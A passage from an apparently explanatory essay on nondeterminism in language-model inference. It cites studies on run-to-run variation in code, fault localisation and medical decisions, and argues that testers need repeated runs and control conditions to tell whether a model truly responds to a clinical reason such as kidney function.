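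In practice, identical requests to a language model often produce different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, investigates why. As Willison (2025) quotes it, the primary reason is that server load varies. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. Because computers round numbers, the order can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting the enormous number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. msuiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, reports that Thinking Machines' researchers sent one request 1,000 times to a large open model and got 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical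 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's answers.

Whether a model recommends a drug could depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. That number would then be a cause of the recommendation, but not a reason for or against giving the drug.

A model can word its answer differently from run to run without changing its decision. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts to two small models at a temperature of 0 and counted distinct answers, which made up about 24 per cent of runs for one model and 9 per cent for the other. Harmless paraphrases count as distinct answers by this measure. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the code in each experiment at a temperature of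 0, and every version was correct. In other tasks the answer itself changes. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) reports 13 runs at a temperature of 0 in which models looked for the faulty lines in a program. They picked different lines on different runs in 42 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of programs.

Results on medical questions are often more stable. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 models three times each on 1,273 questions. The least consistent model gave the same answer in all three runs on 92.3 per cent of questions, and several models did so on every question. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested 12 models ten times on each clinical decision at a temperature of 1, where chance plays a large part. In the typical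 case, 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times.

A system can be consistent without being responsive to reasons, like a pump that never stops. Consistency also depends on what surrounds the model. *ALLMTS* (2026) compares four methods of judging how urgently patients need care, with ten runs on each of 50 scenarios. The least consistent method, which used web search, changed its answer between runs on 13 of the 50.

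The study closest to the dosing case is *Same Patient, Different Order*, in which Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small open models place medical orders in a simulated record system. They gave each model 50 tasks, and in some of these, whether to order anything depended on a laboratory result. They ran each task five times per model at each of two temperatures, with identical inputs, for 1,000 runs in total. They then compared the orders themselves instead of the benchmark's pass or fail marks.

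At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed an order at least once in 43 of the 50 tasks. In 26 of those it ordered on some runs and not on others, and in 28 the dose, a recorded value or the thing it was testing for varied between runs. At a temperature of 0.05, it ordered on some runs and not on others in only one of 21 tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues stress that their rates don't generalise, and both models were far weaker than the best available in 2026, but the study shows that noise can affect whether a patient gets a treatment. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave every run the same failing mark although the orders differed, so its marks often hid this variation.

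Random variation may also be greatest in close cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an automated grader marked the same answers five times and changed about 3 per cent of its verdicts at least once. Every change involved an answer that the grader had given nearly even odds of passing. If dosing software behaves the same way, its output will vary most for patients whose kidney results are near the threshold, where a tester might most want to know whether it reacts.

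### Why one run per condition is not enough

Suppose a tester asks a model about a patient with failing kidneys, and the model withholds the drug. The tester changes the kidney result to normal and asks again, and the model orders the drug. A model that ordered the drug in half of all runs, whatever the kidney result, would produce the same pair of answers a quarter of the time, so the change could be random variation rather than a reaction to the kidney result.

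Less noisy systems produce the pattern less often, but a tester who needs only one scenario can keep looking. The first pump, with its sticking valve, gives the right pair of results about once in 50 attempts, so it has an 86 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100. A tester who reported only that attempt would have shown only that the valve is worn.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that AI agents score much higher on programming problems when one success in several attempts is enough than when every attempt must succeed. They collected 60,000 attempts at a standard set of 500 software problems, running the full set ten times for each combination of model, supporting software and temperature. A combination's score on a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation.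 One agent solved 34.4 per cent of problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent all five times.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that "One run is one draw." A single withheld dose is compatible with a rate of 2, 5 or 97 per cent. A tester can identify the second pump with a few repeated runs. If it withholds the dose in all five runs with kidney failure and in none of five without, noise of 2 per cent is an implausible explanation, because the first pump would withhold five doses in a row about three times in a billion. The third pump is much harder to identify. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 590 runs in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 5 and 2 per cent. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the necessary number of runs in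 advance.

Even many runs can mislead if the tester changes something besides the reason. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) examines how models' advice to patients changes when someone rewrites the case description. In cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewriting, one model's accuracy fell by 12.5 points on whether the patient should see a clinician and by 19.5 points on whether to order a test or referral. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point on average. The models' answers depended on the rewriting, so the change isn't noise, but the rewriting gave the physicians no reason to change their advice.

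A tester who adds kidney failure to a patient's record may also make the record longer or more alarming, and the model may respond to that instead. To check for this, the tester can do a third set of runs, adding something equally long and alarming that has no bearing on the drug, such as a broken wrist. If the model withholds the dose as often for the broken wrist as for kidney failure, it isn't doing so because of the kidney failure.
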